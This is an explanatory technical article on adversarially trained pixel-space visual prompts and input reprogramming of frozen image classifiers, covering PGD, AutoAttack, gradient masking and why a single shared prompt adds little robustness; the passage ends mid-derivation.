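# Adversarially trained pixel-space visual prompts and input reprogramming of frozen classifiers

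## What is a visual prompt, and what would it take for one to make a classifier robust?

A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels that a user adds to every image before passing it to an image classifier. The classifier is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the pattern is learned. Researchers first used such patterns to make a frozen network perform a task it hadn't been trained for, which is called input reprogramming. Since 2022, some researchers have instead tried to use them to defend against adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Making a classifier robust normally means retraining it, which requires access to its weights and a lot of computation. A prompt that did the same job would require little more than one addition per image.

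*Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) starts with a typical classifier, a ResNet18 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. ResNet18 is a convolutional network of modest size, and CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The classifier labels 94.92% of the test images correctly. When an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest, it labels none of them correctly. An ordinary visual prompt, trained only on unattacked images, barely changed the results, with 94.48% accuracy without the attack and 0% with it. An owner who cannot change the network's weights can still try a prompt whose training takes the attacker into account.

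### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition. Let $g$ be a classifier that computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and answers with the highest-scoring class, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $c$. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

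$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq c, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d .$$

The middle condition limits the change to any single pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The last condition keeps $x'$ a valid image, where $d$ is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image).

To find such an image, an attacker turns training upside down. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which measures how badly the network does on image $x$ with true label $y$. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, moving every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

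$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ pulls any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but at very similar values of the loss. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

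Their defence follows from the same formula. If PGD approximates the worst image an attacker can produce, a trainer can choose weights that do well on that worst image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

This method, called adversarial training, in practice alternates between attacking the current batch of training images with PGD and updating the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the attacked versions. A wide ResNet that reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after normal training reached 87.3% after adversarial training, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Network size mattered a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting one class for every image, although networks of the same size learned the task well without attacks. This is discouraging for prompts, which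 have far fewer adjustable values than even a small modern network.

Adversarial training has improved since then, though always by changing weights. The top model in the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It scores 93.68% on unattacked images (its standard accuracy) and 73.71% under attack (its robust accuracy). The model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. Robust networks also still have substantially lower standard accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture, as the comparisons in *VanillaBench* (2026) show.

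The leaderboard's 73.71% comes from AutoAttack, the test that Croce and Hein built because PGD often makes a defence look better than it is. PGD uses a fixed step size, which may suit one network and not another, and it usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability that the network derives from it. The gradient is then

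$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the coefficients shrink towards zero. The computer then rounds them to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any decision. In this situation, called gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them.

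AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these climbs the cross-entropy loss, and the other a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

with $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ the highest and third-highest scores. (AutoAttack uses a variant of it that aims at particular wrong classes.) The remaining two are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients at all. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The differences can be enormous. One published defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version and 0% against the rescaling-proof one. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers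 had reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The network of Mądry and colleagues held up comparatively well, at 44.04%. Croce and Hein offered the ensemble as a minimum test and not as the last word. It has kept its standing: *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

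### From reprogramming to visual prompts

Learned input patterns began as a form of attack. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, had in mind someone who steals computation from another party's classifier, for instance by making a photo service solve the image puzzles that keep out spam accounts. They took six networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and set them to counting. A small picture, 36×36 pixels, showed between one and ten white squares. Elsayed and colleagues placed it in the middle of a 299×299 image and filled the surrounding area with a learned pattern

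$$P = \tanh(W \odot M),$$

where $W$ holds the learned values, the mask $M$ is 0 in the middle and 1 elsewhere, and the hyperbolic tangent keeps the result within the valid pixel range. Every image got the same pattern. The first ten ImageNet classes stood for the ten possible counts, so that an answer of "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. Training adjusted $W$, and nothing else, until the right class came out.

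The networks counted correctly in 97.6% to 99.99% of 100,000 test images. With other patterns, they classified handwritten MNIST digits with 95.0% to 97.5% accuracy and CIFAR-10 photographs with 58.6% to 69.1%. They did just as well on the digits after Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels into noise, so resemblance between the old and new tasks does not explain these results. The trained weights do matter, since five of the six networks fell to between 10% and 45% on the digits when their weights were replaced with random ones. Adversarial training of the network made almost no difference to digit accuracy, which was 97.52% for an adversarially trained Inception V3 and 97.53% for the ordinary version.

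Elsayed and colleagues also explained why none of this could work on a linear model. Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum, with weights $u$ on the image and $w$ on the pattern:

$$s = u^\top x + w^\top P .$$

In a linear classifier, the pattern adds the same constant to a class's score for every image, so it can push the model towards one answer for all images but cannot change how the model processes any of them. Reprogramming relies on the nonlinear layers of a deep network, where the effect of one pixel depends on the values of others.

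In the linear case, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower $s$ by up to $\varepsilon\|u\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights on the image, whatever the choice of $P$. Moving all the scores up or down is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. Here too, the prompt has to exploit the nonlinearity, by shifting the network into a range where small changes to the image have less effect on the answer.

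*Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to help the classifier, optimising patterns to minimise its loss instead of maximising it as an attack would. The patterns were intended for physical objects, such as a landing pad that a drone must recognise in fog. For each ImageNet class, the researchers learned one patch and pasted it at random positions and angles onto images of that class. A patch one-twentieth the size of the image raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 26.3%. On images degraded by 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, including noise and blur, a patch of that size raised accuracy by 31.7 percentage points on average.

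These gains are large, but they do not carry over to defence against attacks. Whoever paints the landing pad knows that it is a landing pad, so the patch can encode the class. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that, in the limiting case, a designer who controls every pixel could write the correct label into the image. Someone defending a classifier does not know the class of an incoming image, because the classifier is there to determine it. The corruptions were also not chosen to defeat the patch.

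The name "visual prompt" gained currency through Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, who borrowed it from language models, where a well-chosen text prompt can adapt a frozen model to a new task. They learned a single pattern $v$ for each dataset by maximising the probability of the correct label,

$$\max_v\; P_\theta(y \mid x+v),$$

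and added it to every test image. Their first version overlooked the earlier work on reprogramming. In the revised one they acknowledged that for ordinary vision models the two methods are essentially the same, and withdrew their claim to a new method.

Bahng and colleagues did add evidence on large models. With CLIP, a network from OpenAI that matches images to written descriptions, a prompt raised average accuracy over 12 datasets from 54.2% to 78.2%. A linear probe, meaning a new final layer trained on the frozen network's features, reached 83.1%. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the prompt reached only 25.7%, against 72.5% for the linear probe. Prompts helped most on datasets whose images look much alike, which Bahng and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of finding one pattern that works for varied images. They also reported robustness to a change of data source, which is much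 easier to withstand than an attacker who searches for the worst possible change. On tissue images from hospitals absent from the training set, the prompted CLIP scored 89.8% and a fully retrained one 83.3%.

### The forms of a prompt

A pixel prompt can take three basic forms. The simplest covers the whole image and has a separate learned offset for every pixel value. The border prompt of Bahng and colleagues also lies over the image but leaves the centre free, on the reasoning that the object is usually there. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level*, objected that even a border hides part of the picture, such as a cat's ears. They shrink the image first and put the border around it, much as Elsayed and colleagues framed their squares. The table gives the number of learned values for a 224×224 colour image with a border 30 pixels wide.

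| Form | Input to the frozen classifier | Learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, over the whole image | $x + v$ | 150,528 |
| Border over the image | $x + M \odot v$, with $M = 0$ in the centre and 1 at the edge | 69,840 |
| Border around a shrunken image | $\mathrm{pad}(\mathrm{shrink}(x)) + M \odot v$ | 69,840 |

A border of width $p$ on an image with $C$ colour channels, height $H$ and width $W$ contains $2Cp(H+W-2p)$ values. Chen and colleagues used a border of width 8 on CIFAR-10, which has $2\cdot3\cdot8\cdot(32+32-16) = 2{,}304$ values. Because CIFAR-10 images are only 32×32 pixels, this border covers three-quarters of the image and leaves only the central 16×16 pixels untouched.

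Shrinking the image seems to help ordinary accuracy. Wu and colleagues compared image sizes on CLIP, and average accuracy rose from 80.5% when the prompt fully overlapped the image to 82.2% when there was no overlap. Training a pixel prompt adjusts far fewer values than retraining the same CLIP model, which adjusts about 151 million weights. Some authors also use "visual prompt" for learned tokens inserted inside a transformer, but unlike pixel prompts, those require access to the network's interior.

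Learning a pixel prompt is easiest with gradients, and computing them requires backpropagating through the frozen model without changing its weights. Someone who can only query the model has to estimate the gradients. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, tried a leading method for doing this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gained 0.7% over using no prompt.

### Label mapping and the two uses of a prompt

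A classifier trained on ImageNet answers with one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, whatever picture it receives. To use it on CIFAR-10, someone has to decide which of those answers will count as "cat" and which as "ship". The rule that does so is the label mapping. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, write the whole reprogrammed system as

$$f' = O \circ f \circ I,$$

in which $I$ changes the input, $f$ is the frozen model and $O$ translates its output. For classifiers, $O$ is often a matrix with one row for each new class and one column for each old one. It may contain only zeros and ones, so that each new class takes over particular old classes, or it may contain arbitrary weights, so that many old classes contribute to each new one. When the old and new classes are the same, $O$ is the identity and does nothing.

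The choice of output mapping can greatly affect accuracy. Bahng and colleagues used a prompt and a fixed mapping to make a ResNet-50 separate cats from dogs. Accuracy was 100% when they assigned "dog" to the output for a dog breed and "cat" to the output for a cat. It dropped to 62.5% when they swapped the two, even though they trained the prompt for the swapped mapping.

Prompts therefore have two uses, which should be judged differently. In Chen and colleagues' work, the classifier keeps its original task, the mapping is the identity, and the prompt only has to add robustness. Its results should be compared with the 94.92% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy of the network without a prompt, and any loss of standard accuracy is a drawback of the defence. When a network is moved to a new task, the prompt and the mapping must supply the standard accuracy as well. Bahng and colleagues'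 ResNet-50 reached only 54.5% on CIFAR-10 with its prompt. An image that the system already misclassifies cannot count as robust, so the system's robust accuracy cannot exceed 54.5% unless its standard accuracy improves.

### Who moves first, and what the attacker knows

In the usual set-up the attacker changes the image and the defender then adds the prompt. Chen and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

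$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x'+v,\, y).$$

Training a prompt against attacks means choosing $v$ to minimize the average of this quantity over the training images. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, with the pattern $v$ optimized instead of the weights $\theta$.

The perturbation budget limits only the attacker. A prompt doesn't need to be hidden, so it can change pixels as much as the valid range allows, and it usually does. However, the defender must fix the prompt before seeing any test image, while the attacker computes a new perturbation for each one. If the prompt is laid over the image, adding it before or after the perturbation hardly affects which inputs the attacker can produce, because $x'+v$ is the same sum either way, except where values hit the limits of the pixel range. The order does matter if the prompt is a border around a shrunken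 image, because an attacker who perturbs the image before the border is added can't change the border.

A prompt's apparent protection also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows only the bare model computes $x'$ to fool $f(x')$, but the defender feeds the network $x'+v$. Mądry and colleagues measured how much a similar mismatch weakens an attack. Their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% with no attack and 50.0% against seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself. It scored 64.2% when the perturbations were computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they were computed on a copy with ordinary training. A prompt may therefore do well against an attacker who has never seen it only because the perturbations were designed for the bare model.

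An attacker who knows the prompt can overcome this obstacle with almost no effort. The prompt is a constant, so the attacker can treat $f(x+v)$ as another classifier and run unmodified PGD or AutoAttack on it. If a single universal prompt is used for every image, the attacker only needs to know that one pattern.

Some defences hold several prompts, for example one for each class, and use a selection rule to choose among them at test time. An attacker who knows the prompts but ignores the rule may compute a perturbation for one prompt when the system applies another. The choice is also discrete, so the gradient for the current prompt doesn't show how to change which prompt is selected, and this can easily cause gradient masking. Testing such a defence requires an adaptive attack, computed against the whole pipeline including the rule. AutoAttack with its standard settings is not necessarily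 adaptive in this sense, because Croce and Hein designed it to run without adjustment to any particular defence.

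## Why does a single adversarially trained prompt gain so little?

Chen and colleagues first applied adversarial training to a single prompt for all images. Their universal adversarial prompt solves

$$\min_{v\in\mathcal{C}}\;\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x+v,y)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x'+v,y)\Big].$$

The first term is the average loss on unattacked images, and the second is the worst-case loss used in adversarial training. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the unattacked images count, and Chen and colleagues set it to 1. The set $\mathcal{C}$ confines the pattern to the border and keeps pixel values valid. Without the second term, the solution would be an ordinary visual prompt.

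Training alternates between the attacker's problem and the defender's:

1. Take a batch of training images and hold the current prompt fixed. For each image separately, run ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 to find a version $x'$ on which the frozen network, given $x'+v$, has a high loss.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed. Add the prompt to the clean and the attacked versions, compute both losses, and backpropagate their weighted sum through the frozen network to the pixels of the prompt.
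3. Move the prompt a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, then restore the limits set by $\mathcal{C}$.
4. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, since the old ones were aimed at the old prompt.

Because the prompt is simply added to the image, the gradient for the prompt is the same as the gradient for the input. For a batch of $n$ images, the direction of the update in step 3 comes from

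$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\lambda\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i+v,y_i)+\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i'+v,y_i)\Big],$$

restricted to the border. The attacker follows the gradient of one image at a time, while the defender has to follow the average. Where one image needs a brighter pixel and another needs a darker one, their contributions cancel.

### The result on CIFAR-10

The table gives the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' ResNet18 in per cent, with the attack at 8/255.

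| Input to the frozen ResNet18 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10 PGD steps | Robust accuracy, 100 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 94.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 94.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained universal prompt | 27.75 | 16.9 | 16.7 |

A classifier that labels every image "cat" scores 10% on this test set, with or without an attack, because no perturbation changes its output. The universal prompt's robust accuracy is only 6.9 percentage points higher, and the prompt lowers the network's standard accuracy by 67 points. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of ten makes almost no difference, so the attack was not too short.

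The few images that the prompted network gets right are fairly hard to attack. Its conditional robust accuracy, the share of initially correct answers that survive the attack, is 61% (16.9/27.75), compared with 52% for the adversarially trained wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues. This is only weak evidence in the prompt's favour, since a classifier that always answers "cat" has a conditional robust accuracy of 100%. The figures fit a network that has become less sensitive to the content of the image as well as to the attack.

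The loss function helps to explain why training ends up there. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ on every image, attacked or not, so the objective is about 4.6 when $\lambda=1$. If a prompt instead preserves the network's normal behaviour, the clean loss is close to zero, but an attack makes the network confidently wrong. If the attack lowers the probability of the correct class to, say, 0.0001, the adversarial loss is 9.2. So if no available prompt is both accurate and robust, minimising the objective favours one that makes the network's predictions less confident. The small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD failed in a similar way when they predicted the same class for every image.

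Chen and colleagues did not find the result surprising. They wrote that a prompt shared by all data has "limited learning capacity" for defence. This could mean that the prompt has too few adjustable values or that they act in the wrong place. A linear classifier shows how much the place matters.

### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, that answers with the sign of $w^\top x+b$. A prompt only changes the bias, from $b$ to $b+w^\top v$, and the margin that remains under attack is

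$$y\big(w^\top x+b+w^\top v\big)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

The prompt can raise the margin of one class, but it lowers the margin of the other by the same amount, and the attacker's gain stays at $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

For example, suppose each input has 101 values, $x=y\,(1,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.1)$, with equally many inputs in each class. All the weights are 1, the bias is 0 and the budget is $\varepsilon=0.2$. Without an attack, the margin is $1+100\times0.1=11$ and every answer is correct. The attack lowers the margin by $0.2\times101=20.2$, to $-9.2$, which makes every answer wrong.

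A prompt $v$ produces a shift $c=w^\top v$. The positive class withstands the attack only if $c>9.2$, and the negative class only if $c<-9.2$. No value of $c$ satisfies both conditions, so a prompt can make at most half of the inputs robust.

| Change to the classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt with $c=10$ | 100% | 50% |
| Prompt with $c=12$ | 50% | 50% |
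| New weights $w=(1,0,\dots,0)$ | 100% | 100% |

The prompt in the second row adds only about 0.1 to each value. It raises robust accuracy from 0% to 50% without lowering standard accuracy, but always answering "positive" would also reach 50% robust accuracy. Retraining the classifier solves the problem completely, because putting all the weight on the first value gives a margin of 1, and the attack can remove only 0.2 of it.

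Every input thus already contained enough information for a robust answer. But the frozen weights also add 100 weak values to the sum. The attacker can reverse each of these values, turning 0.1 into −0.1, and a prompt cannot remove them from the sum.

The same algebra shows why counting pixels can mislead. In a linear classifier with ten classes and weights $w_k$ for class $k$, the attacked margin of the true class $y$ over a rival $k$ is

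$$(w_y-w_k)^\top x+(b_y-b_k)+(w_y-w_k)^\top v-\varepsilon\|w_y-w_k\|_1 .$$

The prompt affects the prediction only through the ten numbers $w_k^\top v$, and only their differences matter, so nine numbers describe its whole effect. On such a classifier, the 2,304 learned values in Chen and colleagues' border would do no more than nine biases could.

### The same function at a shifted point

A deep network is not linear, but a prompt acts on it in a similarly restricted way. The prompted classifier evaluates the original function $f$ at $x+v$ instead of $x$. The prompt shifts every image, along with the region around it that the attacker can reach, by the same $v$. The distances between images stay the same, because $(x_1+v)-(x_2+v)=x_1-x_2$. The prompted system is robust on an image only if the frozen network already gives the right answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x+v$.

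Let $m_y(z)$ be the score of the correct class at the point $z$, minus the highest score of any other class. The answer withstands every attack within the budget if

$$m_y(x+v)\;>\;\varepsilon\cdot\max_{\|z-(x+v)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla m_y(z)\|_1 .$$

A prompt can therefore help by moving images to where the network's margins are wider or to where its scores change more slowly. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so only the margins can change, and they change in opposite directions for the two classes. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, which gives a prompt a chance of working.

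How good that chance is depends on the frozen weights. In the first layer, the prompt again acts as a bias:

$$W(x+v)+a \;=\; Wx+(a+Wv).$$

Training a prompt against attacks is thus the same as adversarially training only the first layer's biases, limited to the changes that some $v$ can produce. Most convolutional classifiers follow this layer with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. A sufficiently negative bias keeps a unit's output at zero, which blocks both the perturbation and the information from the image.

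The prompt can't set these biases independently. In a standard ResNet for 224×224 images, the first layer turns 150,528 pixel values into 64 feature maps of 112×112, or 802,816 values. The biases a prompt can produce therefore have at most three-sixteenths as many independent directions as there are units.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, found a related equivalence for normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations and then add a bias. Adding a uniform pattern to a feature map is equivalent to tuning the layer's bias without changing its scale. This restriction matters for robustness because the robust solution in the linear example reduced 100 weights to zero, which is a change of scale. An added pattern can imitate that change only by switching units off.

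Zhang and colleagues also moved the pattern from the pixels to the activations inside the network. On a ResNet-101, a pattern at layer 31 was about 5% more accurate on unattacked images than a pixel prompt, with fewer learned values (about 100,000 versus 150,000). Convolutional networks generally did best with patterns in deep layers, and vision transformers with patterns in shallow ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where each architecture represents whole objects and scenes rather than local colour and texture. In a convolutional network, this happens in the deep layers, far from the pixels.

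The shifted-function argument shows what a prompt would have to achieve, but it doesn't prove that a given network lacks a suitable region. Only an experiment can settle that, and Chen and colleagues' result suggests that either their ResNet18 has no such region or training did not find it. There is little reason to expect one, because ordinary training rewards correct answers on photographs, and a photograph with a strong pattern over three-quarters of it is far from anything the network was trained on.

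### Clipping, borders and shrinking

The arguments so far assume that the network receives exactly $x+v$. Actual prompts depart from this in ways that can weaken an attack.

A system that adds a strong pattern to an image usually clips the sum to the valid pixel range. Suppose the prompt adds 0.7 to a pixel value, so every original value above 0.3 becomes 1. If the original value was 0.6, an attacker who changes it by 0.03 doesn't change the clipped value. But the network can no longer tell mid-grey from white at that pixel, because clipping removes image content along with the perturbation.

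This exchange can be worthwhile if the prompt erases the right content. In the linear example, if the system clips every value to the range from −1 to 1, the prompt can add 1.3 to 50 of the weak values and subtract 1.3 from the other 50. Even after an attack, the weak values lie between −0.3 and 0.3, so the first group all become 1 and the second group all become −1. Their contributions cancel, only the first value still affects the answer, and robust accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. Clipping therefore lets a prompt achieve something that a bias cannot. The example is unusually favourable, though, because its reliable and fragile information is in separate places. In a photograph, the same pixels carry both the outline of a cat and the fine texture that an attacker exploits.

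Saturating the entire border in Chen and colleagues' set-up would leave the attacker only the central 16×16 pixels to change, which hold 768 of the image's 3,072 values. The classifier would also have to recognise the object from those 768 values.

A border around a shrunken image reserves part of the network's input for the prompt without covering any of the image. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) calls this a padding prompt, calls a pattern laid over the image a watermarking prompt, and points out that "width" means something different for each. A padding prompt's width determines how small the image becomes, while a watermarking prompt's width determines how much of the image is covered.

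In a linear classifier, an attacker who cannot change the border gains less, because only the weights applied to the image contribute to the gain. A plain black border would have the same effect, so the benefit does not come from the learned values. Shrinking the image also offers limited protection, because each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted average of several original pixels, and an attacker who moves them all by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction moves the average by $\varepsilon$. Shrinking does remove fine alternating perturbations, but an attacker who knows about the shrinking will not use them.

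Zhou, Cheng and colleagues measured both forms in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They froze XCiT-S12, a vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet training, and learned prompts for classifying CIFAR-10 images. The attacker perturbed each image before the system resized or padded it. The perturbation budget was 4/255, half that of Chen and colleagues, with 10 PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. Some runs used a one-to-one label mapping, which matched each CIFAR-10 class to one ImageNet class according to how often the frozen network predicted it. Others used a trained linear layer instead. The table gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent.

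| Prompt | Output | Prompt trained on clean images | Prompt trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | One-to-one mapping | 71.38 / 0.02 | 50.65 / 20.98 |
| Overlay on the whole image | One-to-one mapping | 88.43 / 0.10 | 49.82 / 24.36 |
| Padding | Trained linear layer | 80.72 / 0.13 | 53.71 / 25.37 |
| Overlay on the whole image | Trained linear layer | 93.84 / 12.09 | 74.48 / 44.39 |

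Placing the pattern in a border that the attacker could not change gave no visible advantage. Padding was slightly less robust than the overlay with the one-to-one mapping, and much less robust with the trained layer. The comparison is imperfect because padding also shrinks the input picture and had lower standard accuracy. Still, if a protected border were a strong defence in itself, its effect should have appeared here.

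### One pattern against a perturbation for each image

Whatever the architecture, the attacker can also tailor each perturbation to its image, while the defender has only one pattern. Research on universal perturbations puts the attacker under the same restriction. A universal perturbation is a single small pattern that makes a classifier fail on most images. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, compare the damage that it can do with that of an ordinary attack:

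$$\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\xi,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\xi(x)}L(\theta,x+\xi(x),y)\Big].$$

The left side uses one perturbation $\xi$ for all images, while the right side allows a different one for each image. The inequality holds because an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image can also choose the same one every time. The gap can be large. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) notes that earlier work on ImageNet used universal perturbations of size 10/255, whereas perturbations computed for each image often do considerable damage at 2/255.

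The corresponding inequality for prompts follows in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{v(x)}\max_{x'}L(\theta,x'+v(x),y)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}L(\theta,x'+v,y)\Big].$$

A universal prompt cannot achieve a lower loss than the best prompts for individual images. However, no defender can reach the loss of these per-image prompts, because finding the best prompt for an image requires its correct label and the image as it was before the attack.

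Mummadi and colleagues explain that the best perturbation for one image is usually not the best for another, so images "pull" a shared pattern in different directions. They also noticed that because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, a few images on which the network is confidently wrong can dominate the average loss. To stop an attack from concentrating on those images, they capped each image's loss at $-\ln 0.2\approx1.6$. Shafahi and colleagues independently used a similar cap. Chen and colleagues' objective has no cap, so the images that no prompt can save may have the largest effect on the training of their prompt. A cap might therefore recover some standard accuracy, but it would not give the prompt any new way to act on the network.

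A single pattern can nevertheless do great harm. Shafahi and colleagues computed universal perturbations of size 8/255 for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the best of them reduced its accuracy from 95.2% to 13.08%. Chen and colleagues' prompt could change pixels much more than that but protected very little. Defence is harder than attack because the attacker needs only one wrong answer per image, which can be the same for many images, while the defender has to exclude every wrong answer the attacker could reach.

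Mummadi and colleagues also found that universal perturbations, which are shared across images, work differently from image-specific ones. They trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene and examined the perturbations that fooled it. Image-specific perturbations weakened existing structure, such as the edges of windowsills, and added structure from the scene that the attacker wanted the network to predict. Universal perturbations could only add structure, because weakening an edge requires knowing where it is. For the same reason, a universal prompt can add a pattern that the frozen network responds to, but it cannot restore the edges that an attacker has weakened in a particular photograph.

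The difference remains even when the weights can change. Mummadi and colleagues trained one version of the street-scene network against perturbations shared by several images, and another against perturbations for individual images. A universal perturbation needed a size of about 112/255 to impose a chosen scene on the first version, and 62.5/255 on the second. The order reversed when perturbations were computed for each image, with the first version needing 5.9/255 and the second 11/255.

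### What a shared pattern can and cannot express

"Limited learning capacity" can't refer only to the number of learned values, because a single prompt can teach a network a new task. Elsayed and colleagues used one pattern to make ImageNet classifiers count squares, and Zhou and colleagues used a single overlay with 150,528 values to give a frozen transformer 88.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Zhou and colleagues trained an overlay of the same size against attacks, the same network reached only 24.36% robust accuracy.

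Zhou and colleagues suggest that the small number of trainable parameters may limit the gains from adversarial training, since methods with more parameters gained more. Their own results suggest that the parameters' location matters at least as much. The linear output layer has a weight for each pair of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classes and a bias for each CIFAR-10 class. These 10,010 parameters increased the total by less than 7%, but robust accuracy rose from 24.36% to 44.39%. Much of that rise came from higher standard accuracy, which went from 49.82% to 74.48%, and the rest came from higher conditional robust accuracy, which went from 49% to 60%.

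A reprogrammed network has to give the correct answer at only one point for each image. To be robust, it also has to be correct throughout a 3,072-dimensional region around that point, where an attacker will search for an error.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, worked out in theory when a pattern can reprogram a network at all. They studied networks with one hidden layer of $k$ ReLUs,

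$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\max(w_j^\top x,\,0),$$

whose weights are random and frozen. The new task has two classes, represented by opposite corners of a cube in $d$ dimensions. Each input starts at the corner of its class, and noise then flips every coordinate with a probability somewhat below one half.

Let $\phi$ point towards the corner of the positive class. A hidden unit is helpful if $a_j\,w_j^\top\phi>0$, because it responds mainly to one class and pushes the output towards that class's answer. The other units push the output the wrong way. Englert and Lazić choose a pattern that leaves the biases of the helpful units at zero and gives all the unhelpful units the same negative bias, which reduces their contribution to the output. Such a pattern exists if the hidden layer is no wider than the input, because the equations linking the pattern to the biases then have a solution. Within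 limits on the size of the network and the difficulty of the task, the expected accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100% for large enough $d$.

The pattern in this proof suppresses some of the network's existing units and creates no new features. A random layer contains helpful units for almost any direction. The theorem does not cover attacks. For a pattern to defend the network as well, the set of units it leaves active would have to solve the task and have combined weights that give the attacker little to gain. Whether such a set exists depends on the frozen network.

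Englert and Lazić also proved that no pattern works on some trained networks. They considered data in which two examples of the same class always have a positive inner product and two examples of different classes never do. If training on such data continues indefinitely in very small steps, every hidden unit either vanishes or comes to point in one of two directions, $q_+$ or $q_-$, one for each class. Up to a scaling factor, their result implies that the network becomes

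$$N(x)=\max(q_+^\top x,0)-\max(q_-^\top x,0).$$

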